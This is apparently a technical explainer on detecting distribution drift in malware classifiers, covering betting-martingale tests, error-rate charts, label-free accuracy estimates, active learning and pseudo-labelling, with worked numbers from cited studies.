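A long period without drift makes this test slower to detect a later change. Even fair bets tend to shrink a gambler's money, because a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves only 75% of the original. With the bet used in this test, a typical score after 100 drift-free files is about 0.01, and the score has to recover from that loss before the monitor can raise an alarm.

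Vovk and colleagues split the gambler's money among three strategies: betting on small p-values, betting on large ones, and not betting. They tested this on a model that predicts wine quality ratings by switching the data from white wines to red. With an alarm threshold of 100 and a monitor that used the model's signed errors, the median delay was 55 to 156 red wines, depending on the type of model. The median fell to 29 when the monitor used only each wine's distance from the nearest training example, which needs no labels. But this monitor would also react to new wines that the model rates correctly.

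Two older procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, compare the current score with its own past values, so earlier drops in the score matter less. They do not limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but with a threshold of c, the first false alarm comes after at least c inputs on average. A vendor that receives 300,000 files a day would need a threshold of 30 million to guarantee an average of at least 100 days before the first false alarm.

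### Newer betting tests

The original conformal method adds each new file to the set it compares later files with. Suppose a monitor has 100 old files and then receives drifted ones that are all more unusual than the old ones. The first drifted file gets a p-value close to 0. After 100 drifted files, the average p-value for the next is about 0.25, and after 900 it is about 0.45. The evidence of drift stops growing because new drifted files are compared mostly with earlier drifted files and so look normal.

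*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a case in which the change happens before monitoring starts. Every input the monitor ranks then comes from the new distribution, so it detects no change. Even when the monitor received some unshifted data first, only a small fraction of runs detected a label shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

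Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, keep the reference set fixed instead. But if a fixed set happens to contain too few unusual files, ordinary files keep getting small p-values and the score grows even without drift. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty from every bet to allow for errors in the reference set.

The penalty also lowers the score before any drift begins. In a simulation in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026), the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method rose from 24 inputs when drift began immediately to 216 when it began after 4,000 drift-free inputs. Liu, Prinster and Orabona's method divides the initial money among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so one who starts just after the change has not yet lost any money. On photographs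 that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, it took 51 images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the earlier method. They also proved that some slowing is unavoidable for any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by working out the exact odds of each rank, given the ranks so far. They also show that a bet on high or low ranks misses symmetric changes. If files become both larger and smaller than before, the extra high and low ranks cancel out. They therefore split the money between that bet and a second bet on whether ranks are moving towards the extremes or the middle.

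*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to ignore harmless changes. It runs one betting test on the inputs alone and another on the model's errors. When the input test detects a change, the method gives more weight to older examples that resemble the new inputs, and the error test then checks whether the errors are still unusual. If both tests detect a change, the likely cause is a covariate shift too severe for this adjustment. If only the error test does, the likely cause is strict concept drift.

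On medical spending data with a harmless shift, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. But the error test needs a correct label for each input, so late labels would delay the test for malware.

### Why a small new family can go unnoticed

Suppose a new malware family makes up 0.1% of a stream. A batch of 1,000 files contains one such file on average, and 37% of batches contain none.

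The batch would have to be very large for these tests to detect the family. Adding the family can change the share of files below any value by at most 0.001, so the underlying KS gap is at most 0.001. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance takes a batch of about 1.8 million files and an even larger reference set. If the whole family falls into one of ten equal PSI bins, it adds about 0.000009 to the PSI, which equals the noise expected from a batch of a million files. An old-versus-new classifier trained on half of a 1,000-file batch would usually have at most one example of the family in its training data.

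Waiting longer does not always help a betting test either. In Shaer and colleagues' method, with a fixed reference set of 1,000 files and a 95% allowance for error, a constant bet can gain on average only if the average p-value moves by more than 0.043. The family can move it by at most 0.0005. Reducing the allowance to 0.0005 would take more than 7 million reference files.

Counting only the files flagged as novel can work much better. Suppose a vendor receives 300,000 files a day, 300 of them from the new family, and uses a novelty threshold that flags one ordinary file in 10,000. Ordinary files then produce about 30 flags a day. Even if the threshold flags only 8% of the new family, as in the earlier bell-curve example, the count rises to about 54. Chance alone would rarely cause such a jump, though a batch of unfamiliar harmless programs could.

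### Why a harmless update can trigger every test

Suppose a popular advertising library starts using a new Android function, and the share of apps that call this function rises from 5% to 45%. The KS gap for that feature is 0.40 and its PSI is about 1.1, both far above the usual thresholds. A classifier that looked only at this function would tell old apps from new ones 70% of the time. MMD would probably detect the change too, unless the other features masked it. But if the malware detector gives the function no weight, the change doesn't affect its verdicts.

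Results on simulated network traffic were similar. In Nugraha and Bauschert's *E2D2*, a monitor for intrusion detection flagged every window of traffic after a sudden harmless change in user behaviour and 71% of windows after attackers changed their behaviour. The monitors in the study's main comparison also raised 23 to 54 false alarms per 100 windows without drift. E2D2 lists the one or two features that changed most, which could help an analyst trace an alarm to an update.

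Testing the detector's scores instead of its inputs prevents alarms from updates that don't change the scores. For other alarms, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the old-versus-new classifier rates most likely to be new, then checking whether the deployed model classifies them correctly. In their experiments, this required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. After a large software update, though, the inputs chosen for labelling would probably be mostly harmless updated apps, and a small malware family that arrived in the same week could go unnoticed among the unlabelled inputs.

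## Estimating lost accuracy with few or no labels

Tests on a detector's inputs can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones, so a monitoring team also needs to estimate the detector's current accuracy. If labels arrive promptly, the team can do this mostly by counting errors. Every method that works without labels relies on an assumption about how the data has changed.

### Charting the error rate

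The drift detection method (DDM) is a widely used rule for raising an alarm from a chart of errors. After each labelled input i, it computes the share of errors so far, pᵢ, and the standard deviation of that share, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i). It also stores the lowest values so far, p_min and s_min. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.DDM*, a page of documentation for a software library, gives the two conditions:

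warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

Suppose a detector has been wrong on 2% of 2,000 labelled files, which puts DDM's drift level at 2.94%. If the detector's error rate then jumps to 10%, DDM raises the alarm after about 160 more labels. After 20,000 files at the same 2% error rate, it would need about 500 more, because a long history makes the overall average slow to change.

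ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this problem by discarding old results. It keeps a window of n recent results and tries every way of splitting it into an older part of size n₀ and a newer part of size n₁. It raises an alarm and drops the older part if the two error rates differ by more than:

√(2σ² × ln(2n/δ) / m) + 2 × ln(2n/δ) / (3m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here σ² is the variance of the results in the window, and δ is the maximum chance of a false alarm at each step. With δ at 5%, ADWIN would need about 300 labels after the shorter history and 270 after the longer one. DDM is faster after the shorter history, but its cut-offs do not correspond to any fixed false alarm rate.

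For malware, a chart of all errors can hide the ones that matter most. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 files with 1,000 malicious ones, halving the detection rate from 99% to 49.5% would raise the overall error rate only from 1.00% to 1.05%. A team should therefore chart the detection rate separately, using labelled malicious files, including ones the detector missed.

### Monitoring with a guaranteed false alarm rate

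Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply the betting tests of the previous section to a detector's errors. Their monitor tests whether the expected loss has stayed at or below a limit ε at every step. The loss z can be any number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. After each label, the monitor multiplies its score by:

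1 + λ × (z − ε)

The bet λ can depend only on earlier results. If the error-rate limit is 10% and λ is 2, an error multiplies the score by 2.8 and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 10%, these factors average 1. At 30%, the score typically grows from 1 to 10 in about 15 labels.

As with the earlier betting tests, a monitor that raises an alarm when its score reaches 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever kind of drift occurs. Timans and colleagues monitored about a hundred candidate detection thresholds at once. The guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can be higher than 10%.

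The detection delay was the number of steps between the true error rate first exceeding the limit and the alarm. In one experiment, the monitored model had to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, and the share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. With one label per step and bets based on the last 50 results, the average delay was 349 steps. Raising the alarm whenever the average of those 50 results exceeded the limit cut the delay to 77 steps, but the false alarm rate was above the permitted 10% at 71% of the thresholds. Ten labels per step reduced the betting monitor's delay to 176 steps, but used 1,760 labels during the delay instead of 349.

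These delays assume that the right label arrives straight after each verdict. Suppose a vendor labels 80 files a day, but each label takes 30 days to become trustworthy. DDM's 160 labels cover two days of files, so the alarm comes about 32 days after the change. Using earlier labels would not solve this, because when the detector misses malware that is still labelled "benign", its verdict counts as correct. The chart therefore shows too few errors during the first weeks of a new attack.

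### Correcting for a change in the class mix

Without any new labels, a team can still estimate accuracy if it is willing to assume label shift, a change in the class mix alone. The detection rate d and false positive rate f then stay as they were in the last labelled test. If a share π of the new files is malicious, the share q that the detector flags should be:

q = π × d + (1 − π) × f

Solving for π gives:

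π = (q − f) / (d − f)

This is the black-box label-shift correction. It is "black-box" because it uses only the detector's verdicts. Here is a confusion matrix from an invented labelled test:

| Right label | Flagged | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Benign (9,000) | 90 | 8,910 |

So d is 0.90 and f is 0.01. The next month brings 10,000 files and 278 flags, so q is 0.0278 and π is 0.0178 / 0.89, or 2%. The team can estimate that about 200 files were malicious, and that 180 of the flags were detections and 98 were false positives. Estimated precision has fallen from 91% to 65%, although estimated accuracy has risen from 98.1% to 98.8%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class, and a computer solves them together.

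When malware is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If that rate were 1.5%, the same 278 flags would imply that 1.4% of files were malicious instead of 2%. A weak detector also amplifies any error in q, because the error is divided by d − f. With a detection rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, an error of one percentage point in q becomes an error of ten percentage points in π.

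The larger risk is that the assumption is wrong. Suppose malware still makes up 10% of the files, but most of it has changed and the detector now catches only 188 of the 1,000 malicious files. With 90 false positives, the total is also 278 flags. The correction would indicate that malware had become a fifth as common and that the detection rate was still 90%, when the rate had fallen to 19%. A sudden drop in estimated malware is therefore a good reason to label some of the files that the detector let through.

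### Using the detector's confidence

Average thresholded confidence uses more information than the number of flags. A team sets a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it in a labelled test set equals the detector's error rate on that set. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on new data.

Suppose a detector gets 60 of 1,000 test files wrong, and exactly 60 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.72. If 150 of the next 1,000 files fall below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 85%. This estimate is correct if the detector gets any 150 of those files wrong, because each confident mistake is offset by an unconfident correct verdict.

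The estimate is accurate only if this balance holds on the new data. That is plausible for blurred photographs, which tend to make a classifier both less accurate and less confident. It is less plausible for malware, since a detector can be confident that a program from a new family is benign. A team also can't work out how much malware it is missing from an overall accuracy of 85%, since most of the errors could be false positives.

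### Why every label-free estimate needs an assumption

Imagine two worlds in which a detector receives the same 10,000 apps. Of these, 9,700 have the same labels in both worlds. The other 300 are screen recorders of a kind absent from the training data, and the detector lets them all through. They are harmless in world A, but in world B they send the recordings to criminals, and the detector's features don't capture this behavior.

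| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious apps | 200 | 500 |
| Malicious apps caught | 180 | 180 |
| False positives | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 96% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 36% |

The features, verdicts and confidence scores are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must estimate the same detection rate in both. That estimate is wrong by at least 27 percentage points in one of the worlds. More unlabelled data would not help, because it would also be identical in both.

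An assumption can solve this problem by ruling out one of the two worlds. Assuming label shift, for instance, rules out any world in which malware looks different from before. Assuming covariate shift, where the right label for each input stays the same, rules out neither world, because the training data contained no apps like these 300. That assumption helps only if the labelled data covers the kinds of input that have become common.

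Labelling even ten of the 300 apps would tell the team which world it was in.

### Disagreement between models that fit equally well

Many models can fit the same training data. They tend to agree on inputs similar to that data but can disagree more on other inputs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called D3M that uses this pattern. D3M raises an alarm when accuracy has probably fallen but does not estimate by how much.

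D3M works in three stages:

1. Training: the network's last layer learns a distribution over logits instead of a single set. The average prediction is the detector's verdict, and random draws from the distribution act as alternative models.
2. Calibration: the monitor takes a random batch of held-out inputs like the training data. For each of K draws, it computes the share of the batch on which the draw disagrees with the verdicts, and it records the highest share. It repeats this for many batches.
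3. Use: the monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is in the top α of the calibration values, where α is the chosen false alarm rate.

Suppose that for 20 new files, three draws disagree with the detector on one, two and four files. The maximum disagreement is 4/20, or 20%. If only 5% of the calibration batches had a maximum disagreement of 15% or more, a monitor with α set to 5% raises an alarm.

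The monitor does not need the training data once the detector is in use, which helps when that data is private. The draws mostly agreed with the average prediction, so as a shortcut, Nguyen and colleagues' working version picks each draw's label at random from its probabilities, after adjusting how spread out those probabilities are. Disagreement therefore partly measures the detector's own uncertainty, much as the top probability does.

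The proofs cover an idealised two-class version of the monitor that searches through all the models that fit the training data well. If none of these models disagrees with the detector more on the new inputs than on the old ones, the chance of an alarm is at most α, plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. If the maximum disagreement has risen, the monitor detects this with high probability, given enough inputs.

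More disagreement between models does not necessarily mean less accuracy. The proof that connects the two requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That condition is never met, because the distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, including the event that two models disagree. The guarantee against false alarms therefore does not cover a harmless software update on which the alternative models happen to disagree.

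The experiments are more encouraging. Three of them used data on which a model was known to lose accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm from 50 inputs, with α at 10%:

| Monitor | Heart disease | New photographs | Tissue slides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
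| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test for a change in the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |

Detectron also measures disagreement, but it needs the training data and retrains models during use. Both disagreement methods were far better than the other two on the new photographs, which differ only subtly from the old ones. D3M was less consistent on the heart disease data, where its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points over ten runs.

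A fourth experiment tested whether D3M ignores harmless changes. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted deaths within 14 days, and its performance barely fell in later years. D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to older patients and performed worse, all the methods raised alarms.

D3M cannot detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same. It can also fail if the detector was poorly trained, because the alternative models may already disagree as much on the old data as on the new. Its detection rate is then about as low as its false alarm rate, however many inputs the team collects. It also misses errors that all the models share. In world B, for example, it misses the errors on screen recorders if every model that fits the training data labels them benign.

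### Combining a few labels with many predictions

If a team can label a small random sample of inputs, it no longer has to assume anything about the drift. The difficulty is that estimates from small samples are noisy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the noise with a second model, which predicts labels for the inputs that nobody has labelled. Their estimate of the detector's error rate is:

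η × (predicted error rate on unlabelled inputs) + (true error rate on labelled inputs) − η × (predicted error rate on labelled inputs)

The predicted error rate is the share of inputs on which the detector disagrees with the second model. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled files and 50 labelled ones. The second model disagrees with the detector on 80 of the 1,000 (8%) and on three of the 50 (6%). The detector misclassified five of the 50 (10%). With η set to 1, the estimate is 8% + 10% − 6%, or 12%. This is higher than the 10% from the labels alone because the 50 files appear to have been slightly easier than the rest.

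A bad second model doesn't bias the estimate. Both sets of files come from the same stream, so the model's predicted error rates on them are equal on average and cancel out. But a bad model helps little. If the true and predicted error rates are both about 10%, and true and predicted errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best η is about 0.76 and the 50 labels are as informative as 128 would be without the second model. With a correlation of 0.3, they are only as informative as about 55. The monitor chooses η from earlier results, and η falls to zero if the predictions are useless.

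The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average error rate since release exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which was 25% in most of the experiments. That is lenient for a company that would retrain a detector after each alarm.

In the experiments, each step brought one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones:

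| Experiment | Error rate exceeds the limit | Alarm with predictions | Alarm with labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increasingly noisy photographs, separate second model | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Harder questions for a language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by 30 to 40 steps, or about 12% to 20%. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm in the photograph experiment. Alarms came earlier with a better second model. On the language model's questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest second model and step 450 with the strongest.

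Using predictions can also slow the alarm down, because the combined estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, and the monitor has to allow for this wider range. If the second model is only slightly informative, using labels alone raises the alarm sooner.

The estimate also depends on the labelled inputs being a random sample. Malware analysts usually label suspicious files first, so the detector's error rate on those files would differ from its rate on the whole stream.

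### Changes in the population and faults in the pipeline

Sometimes a detector's inputs change only because the system that prepares its features has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. It might also fall because the software failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, and those users are no more likely to leave than before. The recorded activity can look the same in both cases.

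The company may need to retrain the model if people's behaviour has changed, but if the records are wrong, it should fix the software instead. Retraining on false zeros would fit the model to the fault, and the model would be wrong again once somebody fixed the software. The same could happen to a malware detector if an update stopped its sandbox from recording network connections, because all new programs would then seem not to use the internet.

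Estimates of lost accuracy also depend on the cause. Importance weighting takes old labelled inputs and gives more weight to kinds that have become more common, so it assumes a change in the population. Optimal transport matches each new input to a similar old one and borrows its label, so it assumes that the records have changed but the people have not. Leest and colleagues measured how far each method's estimate of F1 was from the true value:

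| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When it was wrong, the estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Their own method uses the pipeline's logs, which can include, for example, the number of failed record matches. It recreates the known faults in old labelled data, reweights that data to match the current population using features the faults did not affect, and tests the model on the result. On the subscriber data with missing values, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting.

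The method can also estimate which repair would help most. In a simulated twelve-week case with five faults, labels took 37 days to arrive. Repairing a failed match that affected many users would hardly have improved the model, while correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped much more. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The faults in these experiments were artificial, and most of the tests assumed that engineers had already identified them, so real faults may be harder to find.

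### An attacker who copies familiar benign software

Most of these assumptions were designed for unintended changes. Suppose that attackers in the label-shift example had rewritten most of the malware to match the features of common benign apps, so the detector caught only 188 of the 1,000 malicious files. Its accuracy would have fallen from 98% to 91%.

| Method | Assumption | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
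| Label-shift correction | Each class looks the same as before | Malware appears to have fallen to 2% of files, with 90% still caught |
| Average threshold confidence | Confidence and errors still balance | Estimated accuracy stays near 98%, because the disguised files get confidently benign scores |
| D3M | The right label for each input is unchanged, and models disagree where the detector fails | No alarm, because all the models label the disguised files benign |
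| Importance weighting | The right label for each input is unchanged | The disguised files count as additional benign apps |
| Random labels, with or without predictions | The labels are correct | About seven errors in 80 labelled files, up from one or two |

Pipeline logs would correctly show that nothing was broken, but they would not reveal the attack.

Labeling a random sample works because the labels come from evidence outside the detector's features. An analyst or a sandbox can observe what a program does, even if its features look ordinary. A second model can help the team notice lost accuracy sooner if it also uses such evidence. If it relies on the same features as the detector, malware disguised to fool one will probably fool both, and the team will have to rely mostly on its labels.

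Malware that hides its behaviour in a sandbox can be wrongly labelled "benign". If malware is rare, a small random labelled sample will also seldom include any that the detector missed.

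## Choosing samples to label and retraining the detector

The labels used to detect a loss of accuracy can also help to repair it. Most research on malware does this in a monthly cycle. The detector scores the month's new files, a rule selects some of them, and analysts label those. The researchers then retrain the detector on the old and new labels together and test it on the following month's files. Choosing the files that the detector is expected to learn most from is called active learning.

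Chen and colleagues measured how much this helps, using Android apps from 2012 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. After one year of training data and no updates, a detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. A detector that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average over the whole period. With 200 new labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% and their own missed 9%. False positive rates were 0.86% and 0.48%. (The 14% and 9% are averages for July 2013 to December 2018, because the earlier months served for training and tuning.)

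No analysts took part in this experiment or the similar ones below. The researchers looked up each selected app's eventual VirusTotal verdict and treated it as an instant, correct label. Miller and colleagues showed that labels assigned in hindsight make a detector look better than it is, so real teams will probably see smaller gains.

### Random, uncertain or unfamiliar files

The simplest rule is to label a random sample. Uncertainty sampling picks the files with the least certain predictions, such as those with a predicted probability of being malicious close to 50%. Novelty-based rules use scores such as those from CADE or Transcendent to pick the files least like the training data.

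Labeling randomly chosen samples helps, but labeling the samples the detector is least certain about (uncertainty sampling) helps more. Alam and colleagues tested both methods with 50 labels a month and a detector built from decision trees (XGBoost). On apps from 2020 and 2021, F1 was 62.5 with random sampling and 81.3 with uncertainty sampling. On the 2013–2018 apps, the scores were 79.2 and 88.7.

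Novelty scores did not do better than uncertainty when the detector stayed the same. These are results from Chen and colleagues, with 200 labels a month:

| Detector and selection rule | Malware missed, 2013–2018 | F1, 2013–2018 | Malware missed, 2020–2021 | F1, 2020–2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear detector, uncertainty | 14.1% | 88.5 | 40.3% | 70.2 |
| Linear detector, Transcendent's credibility | 16.2% | 88.2 | 40.9% | 69.9 |
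| Linear detector, CADE's distance | 21.7% | 84.5 | 51.3% | 59.1 |
| Their detector and rule | 9.4% | 92.7 | 27.7% | 80.5 |

CADE tends to place new malware among benign apps, where its distance score is low, which may explain its poor result. CADE did better when Chen and colleagues replaced the linear detector with a neural network that took CADE's compressed version of each app as input. F1 reached 90.0 on the older apps and 71.2 on the newer ones, slightly above the linear detector's scores with uncertainty sampling.

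Uncertainty sampling also misses some errors, because it never selects malware that the detector confidently calls benign. Herzog and colleagues measured how many it misses on apps from 2022 to 2024. The 400 most uncertain apps each month contained 17% to 31% of that month's errors, depending on the detector and the uncertainty score, while a random 400 would have contained about 12%. Selecting by uncertainty therefore found more errors than random selection would have, but still missed most of them.

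### Three rules for distances between apps

The method of Chen and colleagues tries to reduce these confident misses by changing how the detector represents apps. A neural network called an encoder turns each app into a list of numbers, and a second network classifies the app from that list. Training pushes the distances between apps towards three rules, where m is a fixed margin:

1. Two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be at most m apart.
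2. Two apps from the same malware family should be as close together as possible.
3. A benign app and a malicious app should be at least 2m apart.

For two apps at distance d, the penalty is max(0, d − m) under the first rule, d under the second and max(0, 2m − d) under the third. If m is 10 and two apps are 12 apart, the penalty is 2 if they are malware from different families, 12 if they are malware from the same family, and 8 if only one of them is malicious. Training minimises the average penalty for each kind of pair plus a weighted classification loss, which penalises wrong verdicts.

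Unlike CADE's training, hierarchical contrastive learning keeps all malware in one broad region, in the hope that a new family will land there too. In the earlier Admogo example, it placed the new family with the other malware.

### The pseudo loss

Chen and colleagues also needed an uncertainty measure that took the distances into account. They first observed that ordinary uncertainty is a kind of training loss. If a detector is 90% sure that an app is benign, and we assume that "benign" is the right label, the classification loss is −log 0.9. This loss grows as the detector becomes less sure, so ranking apps by loss gives the same order as ranking them by uncertainty.

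The pseudo loss applies the same pretence to the distance rules. It finds the new app's nearest neighbours in the training data, gives the new app its predicted label, and computes how badly the distances break the first and third rules. (It omits the second because the detector does not predict a family.)

Suppose again that m is 10, and the detector labels a new app benign. Among its five nearest neighbours, three are benign, at distances of 4, 8 and 12, and two are malicious, at distances of 6 and 10. Benign neighbours are penalised only for distance beyond 10, so their average penalty is (0 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 0.7. Malicious neighbours are penalised for being closer than 20, so their average penalty is (14 + 10) / 2, or 12. The method adds the weighted classification loss to the total of 12.7. If all five neighbours were benign and within 10, the distance part would be zero.

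A high pseudo loss marks an app whose neighbours' labels differ from the detector's prediction. An app from a new malware family that is surrounded by benign apps would still get a low score, so nobody would label it.

The rule worked well on the ransomware family Mecor. In June 2014, Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that the new detector missed, and neither that detector nor the linear one caught any of its samples. The pseudo loss selected some Mecor apps for labelling that month, and the new detector's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling selected none for the linear detector, whose F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

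On average, the new detector improved F1 more than the new selection rule did. With 200 labels a month on the older apps, replacing the linear detector with the hierarchical one raised F1 from 88.5 to 91.5 when both used ordinary uncertainty sampling. Replacing uncertainty sampling with the pseudo loss added another 1.3 points.

Chen and colleagues also say that their method cuts labelling eightfold, because it reached an F1 of 89 with 50 labels a month and the best earlier method needed 400. This is correct, but F1 rises so slowly with extra labels that a small lead in F1 looks like a large saving in labels. The linear detector scored 87.7 with 50 labels a month.

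### Starting from the old model

A team can retrain a neural network from scratch each month (a cold start) or continue training from last month's weights (a warm start). New labels are few compared with the initial training data, so if analysts label 5% of a month's apps, those apps may make up less than 1% of the training set and can have little effect on a network trained from scratch. In a warm start, the network already classifies the old apps well, so the new ones produce the largest losses and influence training the most.

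Chen and colleagues conclude that warm starts are better for neural networks that detect malware, but their results are mixed. They compared warm and cold starts using their improved version of CADE on two datasets, with four labelling budgets each. The warm start had the higher F1 in five of the eight comparisons, but with 400 labels a month on the newer apps, its F1 was ten points lower. A team should probably test both on its own past data.

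### Later tests with stronger rivals

Alam and colleagues repeated the test with 50 labels a month and got a different winner. The table compares their F1 scores with the original ones:

| Detector | 2013–2018, original | 2013–2018, repeated | 2020–2021, original | 2020–2021, repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical contrastive learning | 89.2 | 86.7 | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| Boosted decision trees, uncertainty sampling | 77.9 | 88.7 | 61.1 | 81.3 |

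The decision trees went from far behind to clearly ahead. Alam and colleagues had removed duplicate apps from both datasets, tuned the detectors again and used a different set of features for the older apps, any of which could have contributed. Duplicates may have inflated the results of a method based on similarity, since a new app that copies a labelled one is easy to classify. But the trees also gained 20 points on the newer apps, which removing duplicates seems unlikely to explain. Careful tuning may matter more than the choice between these two methods.

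Herzog and colleagues also tested hierarchical contrastive learning, with 400 labels a month. On apps from 2022 to 2024 it had an F1 of 39.1, hardly better than the 38.5 of DeepDrebin, a much simpler neural network. It was the best of five methods on the 2020–2021 apps but not on two older datasets. The 400 apps with the highest pseudo loss included 17% of the detector's errors, compared with 27% for the 400 with the highest ordinary uncertainty. In the last six months, the pseudo loss ranked errors no better than chance.

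Herzog and colleagues adapted the original method's training and chose apps for labelling by ordinary uncertainty, so this is not quite a fair test of that method. Still, two independent groups have now found that simpler methods can match or beat it. Uncertainty sampling with a well-tuned standard detector is a sensible starting point, and a more elaborate method is worth adopting only if it performs better on a team's own data.

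### Detectors that label their own training data

Waiting for analysts to label new files leaves users exposed, so some researchers use the detector's own predictions as labels. They retrain it on its confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if these were correct.

Retraining a detector on its own predictions can work when change is gradual. If this month's malware differs slightly from last month's, the detector still classifies most of it correctly, and retraining adjusts its decision rule slightly in the right direction. But retraining can also reinforce errors. Suppose a new malware family of 300 apps arrives and the detector labels each app benign with 97% confidence. The apps are then added to the training data as 300 benign examples. After retraining, the detector labels them benign with even higher confidence, and it may begin to pass other malware that resembles them.

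DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, combined several simple models that updated themselves with their own pseudo-labels and needed no human labels after the initial training. According to Alam and colleagues, a later study tested it with a realistic share of malware and found that its errors fed back into its training until its performance suddenly collapsed. An improved version, DroidEvolver++, also deteriorated quickly when it relied only on pseudo-labels. When Alam and colleagues tested DroidEvolver++ on Windows files from 2018, it wrongly flagged 25% of benign files, while detectors that had never been retrained flagged 3% to 6%.

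ADAPT, the method of Alam and colleagues, tries to limit the feedback in several ways.

It uses different confidence thresholds for the two classes. In tests on the older Android apps, the starting threshold was 96% to 98% for a benign pseudo-label, but only 63% to 70% for a malicious one. The reasoning is that malware authors have a motive to imitate benign apps, while developers of benign apps have no motive to imitate malware. Each month, the thresholds also move towards the detector's average confidence in that class:

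new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × starting threshold

If the starting threshold for malware is 70%, the average confidence is 80% and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 75%.

ADAPT also creates altered copies of the training files by swapping in feature values from other files of the same class. It keeps a copy only if the detector still gives it the original label. Finally, it blends pairs of files. A mixture of 70% of a malicious file and 30% of a benign one gets a label of 0.7, which discourages overconfidence in the detector. The detector then retrains on all of this and the original human-labelled data.

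The table gives F1 scores for XGBoost. In the last column, the detector retrained on correct labels instead of pseudo-labels, but without the altered and blended files:

| Test files | Never retrained | ADAPT | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android, 2020–2021 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android, 2013–2018 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows, 2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows, 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
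| PDF, 2012 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

ADAPT improved every score in the table without any new human labels. The gains were largest on Android, where the detector had degraded most, but it still missed 57% of the 2020–2021 malware. On the 2013–2018 apps, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 2.3%. The low threshold for malware let in more and more mislabelled benign apps, especially after the fourth year.

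A few human labels helped much more. With 50 labels a month chosen by uncertainty sampling, the same kind of detector reached an F1 of 81.3 on the 2020–2021 apps. That is higher than the 68.3 for correct labels in the table, probably because Alam and colleagues tuned the detector separately for each experiment. Adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels to the 50 human ones raised F1 by only 0.4 points on these apps and 0.7 on the older ones. Pseudo-labels seem most useful while a team waits for human labels.

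### Learning when to ask for a label

*DRMD* uses a single decision to either classify an app or reject it. An analyst labels the rejected apps, and the detector can then retrain on them.

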